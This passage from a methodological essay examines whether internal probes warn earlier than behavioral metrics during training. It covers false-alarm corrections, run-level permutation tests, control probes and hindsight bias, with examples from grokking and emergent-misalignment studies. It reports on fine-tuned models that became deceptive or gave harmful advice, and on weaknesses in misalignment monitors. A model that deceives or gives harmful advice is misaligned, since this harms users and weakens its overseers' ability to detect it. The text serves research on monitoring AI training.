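A study with 25 directions at each of 40 layers has 1,000 probes. If the change begins at step 4,000 and there is a checkpoint every 100 steps, the researchers read each probe 40 times before the change, for a total of 40,000 readings. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a probe that measures only noise has about a 5% chance of a false alarm in that period, but 1,000 such probes produce about 54 false alarms.

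The choice of alarm rule is a third search. The single-reading and two-reading rules from the worked run give false alarms in 13% and 5% of negative runs, so researchers who try both and report whichever alarm is earlier have a false-alarm rate of up to 18%. Trying different baselines, smoothing windows and persistence requirements adds more chances of a false alarm. Rules applied to the same readings often agree, so trying ten rules usually raises the false-alarm rate less than using ten times as many probes.

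### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 5% over 40,000 readings, each reading can have at most a one in 800,000 chance of a false alarm. That requires a threshold of about 4.7 standard deviations. A probe that follows x reaches this threshold, on average, at about step 4,940 instead of step 4,600.

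| Independent probes | False crossings at three standard deviations | Chance of at least one | Threshold for a 5% rate | Step at which a true signal reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 3.0 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 42% | 3.7 | 4,730 |
| 100 | 5.4 | over 99% | 4.2 | 4,840 |
| 1,000 | 54 | nearly 100% | 4.7 | 4,940 |
| 2.1 million | 113,000 | nearly 100% | 6.1 | 5,220 |

The last row has as many candidates as the sparse autoencoder from which Wang and colleagues selected the toxic persona feature. Even there, the correction delays the alarm by only about 620 steps, because extreme values quickly become rare under a normal distribution and the signal is strong, ending 20 standard deviations above its baseline. A signal that levels off at four standard deviations would, on average, never reach the threshold for 1,000 probes, so a wide search can miss a weak signal that a narrow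 one would find.

Bonferroni is also too cautious when probes are correlated, as probes for neighboring layers or similar directions usually are. If the 1,000 probes fell into 20 groups with identical readings within each group, there would be only 800 separate tests before step 4,000. A threshold of 3.8 standard deviations would be enough, and the true alarm would come at about step 4,770. Treating the probes as independent would delay it by 170 steps for no benefit.

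The thresholds in the table could also be too low because they assume normally distributed noise. Real readings may reach extreme values far more often than a normal distribution predicts, and a few short runs provide too little data to estimate how often noise reaches 4.7 standard deviations.

### Thresholds from the largest false reading

Brain-imaging researchers, who test thousands of locations at once, often set their thresholds from the data instead. At least one false alarm occurs exactly when the largest reading exceeds the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain-scan statistics, points out. It is therefore enough to know how large the largest reading gets when nothing is happening. For a training study, the procedure would be:

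1. Take a set of negative runs and read every probe at every checkpoint.
2. Put all probes on the same scale, for example in standard deviations from each one's baseline.
3. Record the single largest reading in each run, whichever probe and checkpoint it came from.
4. Set the threshold so that only 5% of these maxima exceed it.

The maximum and the threshold are both lower if many probes are copies of one another, and higher if the noise has extreme values. Researchers can account for their search over alarm rules by applying every rule to the negative runs in the same way.

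The number of negative runs limits how low a false alarm rate this method can guarantee. With 19 negative runs, researchers can use the highest of the 19 maxima as the threshold, and a comparable new negative run then has a one in 20 chance of exceeding it. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* has only 12 runs that did not grok, so the lowest rate the method can guarantee there is one in 13, or 7.7%.

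A popular alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among all positive results. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes this for selecting features. It creates artificial "knockoff" features that have the same correlations as the real ones but no link to the outcome, and uses them to estimate how many selected features are false. This is a sensible way to list features worth studying, but it is poorly suited to finding the earliest alarm. *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* (Rousselet, 2024) simulated 15 groups with no effect alongside five with an effect. As the real effects grew, standard false discovery rate corrections produced more false positives among the other 15. A working probe produces many true crossings late in training, which would loosen the threshold for the early readings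 that determine the alarm date.

Rousselet also warns that the first significant reading is not a test of when an effect began. Researchers who use it to date the onset are treating earlier, non-significant readings as evidence of no effect, without testing the difference between before and after. In Rousselet's simulations, an algorithm that searched directly for the change point dated onsets better than methods that tested each time point separately. A developer who wants an alarm still has to act on the first threshold crossing, but researchers who want to know which signal changed first can fit a change point to each signal.

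### Why two rising curves correlate

Some studies look for a probe whose curve correlates with the behavior over training. Such a correlation is weak evidence, because almost any two quantities that rise over training will correlate. In the worked run, the step number has a correlation of 0.94 with x over the 10,000 steps, although it contains no information about the network.

Curves without a steady trend can have the same problem. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random change. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, simulated pairs of independent walks and measured their association by distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and also detects relationships that aren't straight lines. The average was about 0.5 whether the walks had 50 steps or 5,000, so longer walks did not help. According to *Nonsense rank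 correlations between independent random walks* (2026), comparing ranks instead of values does not solve the problem either.

Correlations between measurements from one training run can look more significant than they are because standard tests treat the time points as independent. The weights at step 5,100 are the weights at step 5,000 plus 100 small updates, so a probe that happens to read high at one checkpoint will probably read high at the next. A hundred readings from one run may contain only a few independent pieces of evidence.

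Shuffling the time points makes this worse. A permutation test compares the real result with results from rearranged data. It is valid only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that when there is no effect, rearranging them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, note that correlation between successive measurements violates this condition. Shuffling turns a smooth curve into a jagged one, and jagged curves rarely correlate by chance, so the original correlation looks exceptional. When Zhu and Xie shuffled the time points of one walk in each pair, a test with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly found a link in 94% of pairs with 100 points and in all 300 pairs with 500 points.

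The test worked correctly when Zhu and Xie applied it to the changes from one step to the next, which are independent in a random walk. Researchers could likewise test whether a probe's readings change in the same intervals as the behavior. But this wouldn't test whether their levels are related, and it could miss a probe whose readings change well before the behavior does.

### Shuffling whole runs

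The solution is to shuffle whole runs. Winkler and colleagues describe data in which observations within a block depend on one another but the blocks can be exchanged, and in a training study each run is such a block.

Suppose that researchers have eight runs, 1,000 probes and the step of the event in each run. They want to know whether any probe's alarm tends to come later in runs where the event comes later. They compute this correlation for every probe and keep the highest. Then they randomly reassign the eight event dates among the runs, repeat the whole search and again keep the highest correlation. After B such shuffles, the p-value is

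> p = (1 + number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real data) / (B + 1)

Shuffling the event dates among runs leaves every curve intact, so the dependence between checkpoints and between probes is the same in the real and the shuffled data. Each shuffle also repeats the full search, so the p-value needs no further correction for the number of probes. But three runs can be matched with three event dates in only six ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.17, no matter how many checkpoints the researchers saved. With four runs there are 24 ways, and the minimum is 0.04. If the learning rate delays both the alarm and the event, runs with different learning rates are not exchangeable, so the researchers should shuffle only among runs with the same settings.

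Neuroscience has a close parallel. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, track how rewarding an animal expects each action to be. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied a standard analysis to simulated neurons whose activity was a random walk. It classified 42% of them as tracking these values, though chance alone should have produced about 10%. Doubling the number of blocks of trials did not reduce the error. The researchers then compared each neuron's activity with the values from its own session and with those from other sessions. In recordings from an earlier rat experiment, this reduced the share of neurons that seemed to track the values from 32% to 3.6%.

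The stricter test also misses real effects. Among simulated neurons that did track the values, it detected 29%, compared with 42% for the standard analysis. A later study, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalyzed earlier recordings to deal with the same problem and still found significant signals in most of the regions it tested. Correcting for slow drift may weaken a claim without refuting it, and so may a probe's failure when researchers shuffle whole runs.

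### Choosing on some runs and scoring on others

Researchers can avoid most of the correction by splitting their runs into two groups. They search freely in one group, choose a single probe, layer and alarm rule, and measure the lead time in the other. Since they test only one probe in the second group, they need to correct only for checking it repeatedly. In the worked run, this lowers the threshold from 4.7 back to 3.0 standard deviations, and the true alarm comes at step 4,600 again instead of step 4,940. They have to split by run and not by checkpoint, because neighboring checkpoints are so similar that choosing a probe on one is nearly the same as choosing it on the next.

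The bias from choosing a layer on the same data used to evaluate it is sometimes small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) trained probes at 12 layers of each model to read information about words. Choosing the best layer on the evaluation data gave an accuracy only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than choosing it on separate data. Luck can inflate the result much more when the choice is among thousands of features, based on a few runs, than when it is among 12 precisely measured layers.

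Researchers can also choose probes and layers without using the outcome. Nghiem and colleagues fixed their seven trait directions before fine-tuning began and chose the layer by testing how strongly each direction changed the original model's replies, so neither choice could depend on which runs later became misaligned. To estimate the uncertainty in their miss rates, they resampled whole runs instead of single checkpoints, which accounts for the dependence between checkpoints in the same run.

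### Random directions, irrelevant concepts and untrained networks

A probe can pass these tests and still not measure what its name suggests. It may respond to any large change in the network, or a trained probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for the second problem in probes trained to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a high score suggests that the probe is memorizing words.

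| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can learn almost any labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on randomly assigned labels. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. The first layer of their language model had slightly higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 points against 26.0. The ranking of checkpoints could also change if words become easier or harder to memorize during training.

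*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks, which test probes on random labels. The paper's own probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74% on random labels. That would make it the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that a high score on random labels doesn't guarantee that the probe alone did the learning, since the model's representations may also help.

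For early warning, the most useful control shows how well a probe could score from the training step alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used similar controls for position. Its probes predicted whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer correctly. States from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. The researchers trained one control probe on labels that depended only on position, and another on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases. In a training study, researchers could shuffle the labels "will become misaligned" and "will stay safe" among runs at the same step. A probe that only measures how long training has lasted would do no better with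 the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

Random directions and irrelevant concepts test whether the choice of probe matters, as it did for the seven traits Nghiem and colleagues studied. The control has to go through the same search as the real probes. If researchers report the best of 1,000 features, they should compare it with the best of 1,000 random directions, since an average random direction is too easy to beat. Random baselines can be strong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) found that a sparse autoencoder with parts fixed at random values did nearly as well as a fully trained one. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for feature interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for probing.

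Probing an untrained network tests whether the information a probe finds was already in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain and, without correcting for multiple tests, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The researchers looked for a similar error in probes of BERT, a language model. They trained probes at each layer to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 1,000 sentences, and repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the real model did much better than guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish its result from those of the random copies at any layer. When they probed for parts of speech, they could distinguish the real model from the random copies only at the middle layers.

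Some results pass the test. The researchers also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m. Predictions from the words alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and predictions from the output of random layers accounted for about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. Subtracting the random network's score leaves what training added, which is the part that could warn of a change during training. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so the more relevant control there is that starting model or a copy fine-tuned on harmless data.

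### Searching both sides equally

Comparing 1,000 probes with one misalignment score gives internal signals 1,000 chances to be early and behavioral signals only one. Researchers could also search many behavioral metrics, including different question sets, specific behaviors such as deception, and the probabilities of fixed harmful answers. The earlier examples of insecure code and answers formatted as Python strings show that some of these metrics can reveal a change while the usual score is still close to zero.

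The next table again uses the worked run with 100 graded replies per checkpoint and a grader that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary replies. Only one probe and one behavioral metric respond to x, and the rest are independent noise. The false-alarm rate on each side is about 5% or less per 10,000-step negative run, except in the second row. The alarm steps are medians.

| What the researchers search | Internal alarm | Behavioral alarm | Internal advantage |
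|---|---|---|---|
| One probe, one metric | 4,600 | 4,700 | +100 |
| 1,000 probes without correction, one metric | 200 | 4,700 | +4,500 |
| 1,000 probes with correction, one metric | 4,900 | 4,700 | −200 |
| 1,000 probes and 20 metrics, both with correction | 4,900 | 5,000 | +100 |

Without a correction, the search creates an internal advantage of 4,500 steps. Correcting only the internal side makes the probe look worse than the behavioral metric, because the correction covers the 999 useless probes searched alongside it, while the right behavioral metric was used from the start. That result is fair if the researchers knew in advance which metric would respond. If they had to find it among 20, they should correct for that search too, and the internal advantage returns to 100 steps. Here the correction delays the behavioral warning more per candidate, because the behavioral side relies on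 small counts of flagged replies. Metrics based on output probabilities would be delayed less.

Nghiem and colleagues gave most of the rival monitors in their main comparison this kind of advantage. They tried several regression methods on each and reported whichever missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints in the test runs. Beating rivals chosen this way is harder than beating a single fixed baseline.

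### Probes derived from a known mechanism

Some researchers choose their measures without searching through many candidates. Nanda and colleagues found their progress measures for grokking by working out how a trained network adds numbers and measuring the parts of that calculation. If a mechanism determines exactly what to measure, there is only one candidate, and correcting for 1,000 candidates would be a mistake.

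The reply holds if the mechanism was known from other runs and determines the layer, the component and the formula. Often it determines only some of these. For example, a theory may predict that an attention component for copying will form without predicting which one. If the model has 144 attention components, researchers who track the highest score among them are still searching 144 candidates, though a threshold based on the same maximum in negative runs accounts for this automatically. Researchers are also searching if they try several formulas for the mechanism and keep the one that rose earliest.

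A probe that follows entirely from theory is a single candidate, so it needs no correction for a search over probes, but it still needs one for repeated looks and for any choice of alarm rule. The same exemption applies to behavioral metrics. If the mechanism implies that the model will first make a particular kind of error, a test for that error is also a single candidate, and the probe should have to beat that test.

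## Hindsight in choosing either signal

Researchers who know the mechanism behind a change can use it to decide what to measure instead of searching for a probe. But they often work out the mechanism by studying the finished network, then compute the measure on checkpoints saved thousands of steps earlier. The resulting curve may show that the network was already changing at step 2,000, but they couldn't have plotted it at the time because they didn't yet know what to measure.

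### What was known at step t

A signal can give a warning at step t only if it uses information available at step t. It can use the run's checkpoints up to t, the results of runs that had already finished, and any theory about the network. It cannot use later checkpoints of the same run, the final value of either signal, or the knowledge that the event was going to happen. This rules out peaks and midpoints, which can be identified only from later values.

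Choosing a threshold in hindsight is enough to create a lead. Suppose researchers plot the internal signal from the worked run after training has ended. The readings are flat until step 4,000 and then rise, so the researchers set the threshold just above the highest of the 40 flat readings. That threshold is typically about 0.11, compared with 0.15 for the rule of three standard deviations. The alarm now comes at step 4,400 instead of 4,600. There are no false alarms in this run because the researchers put the threshold above every flat reading. In a new run with the same noise, the highest of the first 40 readings is as likely to be above the old maximum as below it, so the chance of a false alarm before step 4,000 is 50%.

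How much a lead proves depends on when the researchers chose the signal:

- Before any run. They take the readout and the alarm rule from theory or from the starting model, so even the first run is a real test.
- On earlier runs. They study finished runs, fix the signal and apply it unchanged to new ones. A lead in the new runs is good evidence, at least for runs of the same kind.
- On the run being scored. A lead shows that the network contained some trace of the coming change, but not that anyone could have recognized it.

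Parts of a signal can have different grades. Nghiem and colleagues fixed their seven trait directions before fine-tuning began, but fitted their regression on earlier runs. If they had adjusted the alarm threshold after seeing the test runs, the whole signal would have dropped to the lowest grade.

### The argument for an earlier warning

A claim that internals gave an earlier warning usually rests on this argument:

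1. The internal signal moved before the behavioral metric did.
2. The behavioral metric was a fair representative of the model's behavior.
3. Therefore, the internals gave an earlier warning than behavior could have given.

A metric fairly represents behavioral signals if no other output-based measure the researchers could reasonably have used would have moved much sooner. The argument also assumes that someone could have read the internal signal at the time. Researchers who already know how a run went may choose a slow behavioral metric or a fast internal one, even without meaning to, and either choice can undermine the argument.

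### Coarse metrics and small tests

The best-known challenge to the fairness of behavioral metrics comes from a dispute about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from them. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps in ability between smaller and larger models came from the choice of metric.

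Exact-match scoring, which gives credit for an answer only if every part is correct, shows how this can happen. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit number right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting a digit right | Chance of getting all ten right | Chance that a 100-question test scores above zero |
|---|---|---|
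| 50% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 45% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 94% |
| 80% | 10.7% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 34.9% | nearly 100% |

Accuracy per digit improves by the same amount in each row, but the exact-match score rises by less than three percentage points over the first two steps and by 32 over the last two. The jump looks even sharper on a small test, because the score will often be exactly zero until accuracy per digit is well above 60%. Quanta Magazine reported that in real addition problems, Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models got the sequence of digits increasingly right, which suggests gradual improvement.

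Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) summarize the wider result in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. Most of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared on tests scored by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. Trends became smoother and more predictable with edit distance, which gives partial credit for nearly correct text, or with the Brier score, which uses the model's probabilities. Larger test sets and more samples per question also helped.

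The same arithmetic applies when the horizontal axis is training time instead of model size. An internal signal that tracked per-digit accuracy perfectly would have moved clearly by the time that accuracy reached 60%, when exact match was still at 0.6%. Researchers comparing the internal signal with exact match would report that the internal signal moved first, even though per-digit accuracy moved at the same time.

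### Sharp changes that survive continuous metrics

Later work showed that a better metric doesn't make every jump disappear. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. All three models did no better than random guessing on two sets of exam questions, MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese), until their training loss fell to about 2.2. Their accuracy then climbed gradually. The same pattern appeared on two sets of math problems.

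Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the exam questions with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer also began to improve at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score improved there too, but it had started improving earlier. This score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on A scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by learning to spread its probability evenly, without learning any answers. Du and colleagues discount the early improvement because the score was still no better than random guessing.

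They are right that the ability had not yet appeared, but a signal can warn of an ability before any of it is present. The early fall in the Brier score could still be a useful warning if it happened only in models that later improved. The 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues also trained stayed close to chance on these tests, so they could serve as negative runs for checking this.

Du and colleagues' main finding also suggests a behavioral warning. Models of different sizes began to perform better than chance at about the same training loss, so a developer training another model on the same data could watch for the loss to approach 2.2. That threshold would come from earlier runs, so it wouldn't depend on hindsight. It wouldn't carry over to a project with different training data because, as they caution, loss values from different data are not directly comparable.

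Sharp differences can also appear between runs with identical settings. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed. To check whether exact-match scoring had created the groups, the researchers also measured the highest loss on any single answer token, which changes continuously, and still found two groups.

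Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, 80 times for each data mixture, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, one group of copies scored near 0% because they had not learned the answer format, while the other scored 25% or more. The distribution of the copies' losses on the answers also had more than one peak (p < 0.001). When the questions made up 5%, most copies scored near 0%, but their losses fell into separate groups.

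The experiment supports both sides of the dispute. The groups are real, because they persist under a continuous metric. But at 5%, accuracy didn't show differences that were present in the model's output probabilities, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. The results are from finished models, so they don't show which metric would have changed first during training.

The debate has since moved on from whether all jumps are artifacts. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites transitions that persist in validation loss. It also describes Krakauer and colleagues' argument that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can show whether an ability is emergent, because that requires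 identifying the internal mechanism. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which changes in behavior reflect real changes in mechanism.

Even though some jumps are real, researchers in an early-warning study have to show that their own metric didn't create the delay. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends trying a continuous score, varying the prompts and looking for internal measures that move before the visible jump. This is good advice for understanding a jump that has already happened. But researchers who search for an internal measure that moved early have chosen it for moving early, so finding one is little evidence of its value as a warning.

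### Smooth metrics chosen after the jump

Shah and colleagues make a similar objection to smooth behavioral metrics. They warn that "a focus on linear metrics may be hindsight bias", because researchers identify these metrics only after seeing a jump in the metric they would naturally have used. A linear metric changes in proportion to the underlying probability of a correct output. People often care about the metric that jumps, such as whether a program passes its tests, and it isn't clear that a smoother one can predict it. Some tasks, including code generation, have no obvious smooth alternative.

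The objection goes against part of the paper's own case. Shah and colleagues base their safety plans on the assumption that general capabilities will improve without large jumps as computing power and research effort grow. Smooth metrics would make that assumption look safer, but the researchers decline to rely on such metrics.

The objection is more serious for some tasks than others. In arithmetic, researchers know the correct answers in advance, and they have known since at least 2023 that the probability of the correct answer may improve before accuracy does. Anyone starting a new run can choose that probability as a metric before training, so using it no longer requires hindsight.

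Misalignment is harder because nobody has a complete list of the harmful replies a model might learn. Suppose that a fine-tuned model unexpectedly advises users to stop taking their medication. Researchers can compute the probability of that advice at every earlier checkpoint, and they may find that it began to rise long before the advice appeared in any sampled reply. But they could have used that rise as a warning only if they had included the advice in their test before training began. The usefulness of a metric based on fixed harmful answers therefore depends on which answers the researchers listed beforehand.

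### Progress measures from a finished network

The best-studied case of hindsight in choosing an internal signal comes from Nanda and colleagues' work on grokking. They worked out how their trained network adds two numbers modulo 113. It places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds by combining rotations. It does this at several frequencies, and each frequency winds the numbers around the circle a different number of times. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the trained network relied on five, which the researchers call the key frequencies.

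They built two progress measures from this. Both start by breaking down the network's logits for all 12,769 pairs of numbers into waves of different frequencies.

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when the researchers keep only the waves at the key frequencies, plus a constant. It falls as the circular method becomes good enough to solve the task by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the researchers remove the key frequencies and keep everything else. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circular method for examples it had previously memorized.

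The two measures divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

Excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss began to drop. Both points mark the start of a change, so the gap doesn't come from comparing the start of one change with the end of the other. The researchers also tested the mechanism directly by removing frequencies from the finished network's logits. Removing any one of the key frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing all the non-key frequencies improved it. This is strong evidence that the network built its general method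 gradually, well before the method showed in test accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues read the key frequencies from the finished network. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, and someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which five to use. Two of their other measurements don't require knowing the key frequencies. The Gini coefficient, which measures how strongly the network's weights concentrate on a few frequencies, rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly throughout circuit formation. It is the better candidate for a live warning, although a developer would still need to know how often it falls the same way in runs that never grok.

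Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen. A version of their measure that could run during training might compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies, with a threshold corrected for testing 56 candidates. This version would also work if a new network settled on different frequencies.

Restricted and excluded loss are behavioral measures under the definitions used here, because they are calculated only from the network's outputs, and output probabilities give the same result as logits. Researchers usually call them internal because it took an analysis of the weights to show which frequencies mattered. The classic example of an internal signal changing first is therefore also evidence that test accuracy represented behavior poorly, since another measure of the outputs changed thousands of epochs earlier.

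Choosing a measure by its final value can also produce an early rise even when the outcome was unpredictable. Suppose 56 quantities each follow a random walk, and researchers afterwards pick the one that ended highest. On average, it will have covered half of its final distance by the halfway point, so its curve looks like steady progress toward the outcome, even though all later steps were still random at that point. The experiments that removed frequencies rule out this explanation for Nanda and colleagues' main result. A study that picks a feature only because it is very active in the final model does not rule it out.

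Barez and colleagues call nearly all evidence for internal early warning retrospective because researchers typically analyze the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it and apply that measure backward to saved checkpoints. The survey extends the criticism to the local learning coefficient, a measure of how flat the loss landscape is around the current weights. The coefficient changes at points that match known stages of development, but researchers matched them only after training, and nobody has yet used it to predict a transition in advance.

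Retrospective evidence can still be good evidence about causes. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a study of language models in which attention patterns for grammar formed before accuracy improved on a grammar test. Suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement, so they contributed to the ability, but this doesn't establish whether someone monitoring a new run could have recognized them in time. In the survey's main example of a forecast made beforehand, researchers used smaller or partly trained models to predict which passages a larger model would memorize. For broader abilities, Barez and colleagues call for tests that fix the prediction before the outcome is known, of which preregistered tests are the strictest.

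### A search for better questions

Hindsight can also help the behavioral signal. In an exploratory experiment with two small Llama models, the experimenter fine-tuned copies on medical advice of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad. The internal signal was the distance between each copy's activations and those of a copy trained only on good advice, measured at one layer on the same prompts. With 5% bad advice, the distance was already 28% of its value with 100% bad advice, and with 10% it was 45%. Judges flagged a meaningful share of replies to a set of 400 open-ended questions only when all the advice was bad.

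The experimenter then had an AI agent rewrite the questions over many rounds. The agent tried to lower the share of bad advice at which two judges both scored a model's answer at least ten points below the clean model's. Averaged over 20 questions, that share fell from about 91% to 76% in the best trial. Questions worked better if they asked the model to choose between specific options, raised the stakes or gave it an excuse to relax its standards. The improved set detected misalignment at 50% bad advice. For the larger model, an existing set of questions about deception worked even better.

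The search halved the share of bad advice needed for detection, which shows how much the first result depended on the questions. But a large gap remained, between 5% and 50%, even though the agent had tuned the questions on the models being compared. That is a point in favor of the internal signal.

However, the distance between activations can't yet serve as an alarm. A distance can't be negative, so two models trained on good advice with different random seeds would also be some distance apart. An alarm threshold would have to be above that distance, and the signal at 5% might or might not exceed it. The search also covered only graded replies. Output probabilities might have shown a change sooner, as might a narrower test, like the code-vulnerability score that rose early in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. As in those experiments, the gap is measured in the share of bad data, not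 in training steps.

### Choosing among misalignment scores

Researchers who pick a misalignment score after seeing the results have many to choose from. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work by Gupta and colleagues (2026) in which the misalignment rate changed substantially when different judges scored the same replies, or when the threshold for the same judge's scores changed. The paper's own benchmark, EMERGE, shows how much the questions matter. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, then used the same judges and threshold to test all 104 resulting models on both the eight questions most studies use and 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior.

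Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the usual eight questions, but discrimination increased by 0.18 on EMERGE's scale, which measures a change as a fraction of the largest possible increase. On this scale, an increase from 50% to 65% of replies would score 0.30. A dataset of misaligned math answers also scored 0.00 on the usual questions, although deception increased by 0.31.

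Across the 104 models, the rate on the usual questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average change over all eight behaviors, but it is a poor guide to which behavior changed. The researchers compared 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on those questions. In the median pair, the largest difference in any behavior was 0.28, four times the 0.07 they would expect from resampling the test items for a single model.

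Suppose researchers compare a probe with behavior during training on insecure code. If they use the usual eight questions, the behavioral alarm may never go off, and the probe will seem to detect something that behavior doesn't show. If they notice afterwards that discrimination increased and use that score instead, the probe's lead may shrink or disappear. Both scores would be accurate, so readers need to know when the researchers chose between them.

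EMERGE can make hindsight less of a problem for later studies. Deception showed the largest increase in nine of the 13 datasets, so researchers have a good reason to choose a deception test before they start a new run. The benchmark tests only finished models, though, so it doesn't show whether deception increases earlier in training than other behaviors do.

### What the four pairings can show

Researchers can choose either signal beforehand, meaning before the run being scored (including on earlier runs), or afterwards. The next table shows the median alarm steps for all four pairings in the worked run, with 100 graded replies per checkpoint and a judge that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary replies. Rules chosen beforehand have a false-alarm rate of about 5%. For rules chosen afterwards, the researchers set the threshold just above the highest reading from the first 4,000 steps.

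| Internal signal chosen | Behavioral signal chosen | Internal alarm | Behavioral alarm | Internal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Beforehand | 4,600 | 4,700 | +100 |
| Beforehand | Afterwards | 4,600 | 4,500 | −100 |
| Afterwards | Beforehand | 4,400 | 4,700 | +300 |
| Afterwards | Afterwards | 4,400 | 4,500 | +100 |

If the researchers chose both signals beforehand, the result shows how much warning a developer would have had from each. A lead for the internal signal supports the claim that this probe warns earlier than this metric, though not necessarily earlier than other metrics. The study by Nghiem and colleagues comes closest to this design, and its median lead was zero.

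If only the behavioral signal is chosen afterwards, the probe is at a disadvantage. If the probe still warns earlier, that is strong evidence for it, because it has beaten the best behavioral metric the researchers could find once they knew the outcomes. Howe's comparison with training loss is of this kind, since Howe set the loss rule's threshold with the outcomes already known. If the behavioral signal warns earlier instead, the model's outputs must have contained an earlier trace of the change. That would refute a claim that only internals could have revealed the change, but developers could not have used the signal as an alarm at the time.

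Most of the evidence that Barez and colleagues call retrospective compares an ordinary behavioral metric with an internal signal chosen after the run. Choosing the signal afterwards makes it easy to find one that changed before the metric did. Such a signal can show that part of the network changed first, and it can be tested on new runs, but it can't show that anyone would have had a warning. A negative result is more informative, because if a wide search with hindsight finds no internal signal that changed early, a probe chosen beforehand from the same candidates would not have done better in that run.

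When researchers choose both signals in hindsight, the comparison depends on how hard they searched for each one. In the worked run, the internal signal leads by 100 steps, the same as in the fair comparison, only because the researchers used hindsight in the same way for both thresholds. If they had also tried 1,000 probes and kept the one that signaled earliest, the internal lead would have been longer. Such a study can help reconstruct the order in which parts of a network changed. To find out whether either signal gives a warning, the researchers would have to fix both and apply them to runs they have not yet seen.

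## Which runs are counted, and testing fixed rules on new ones

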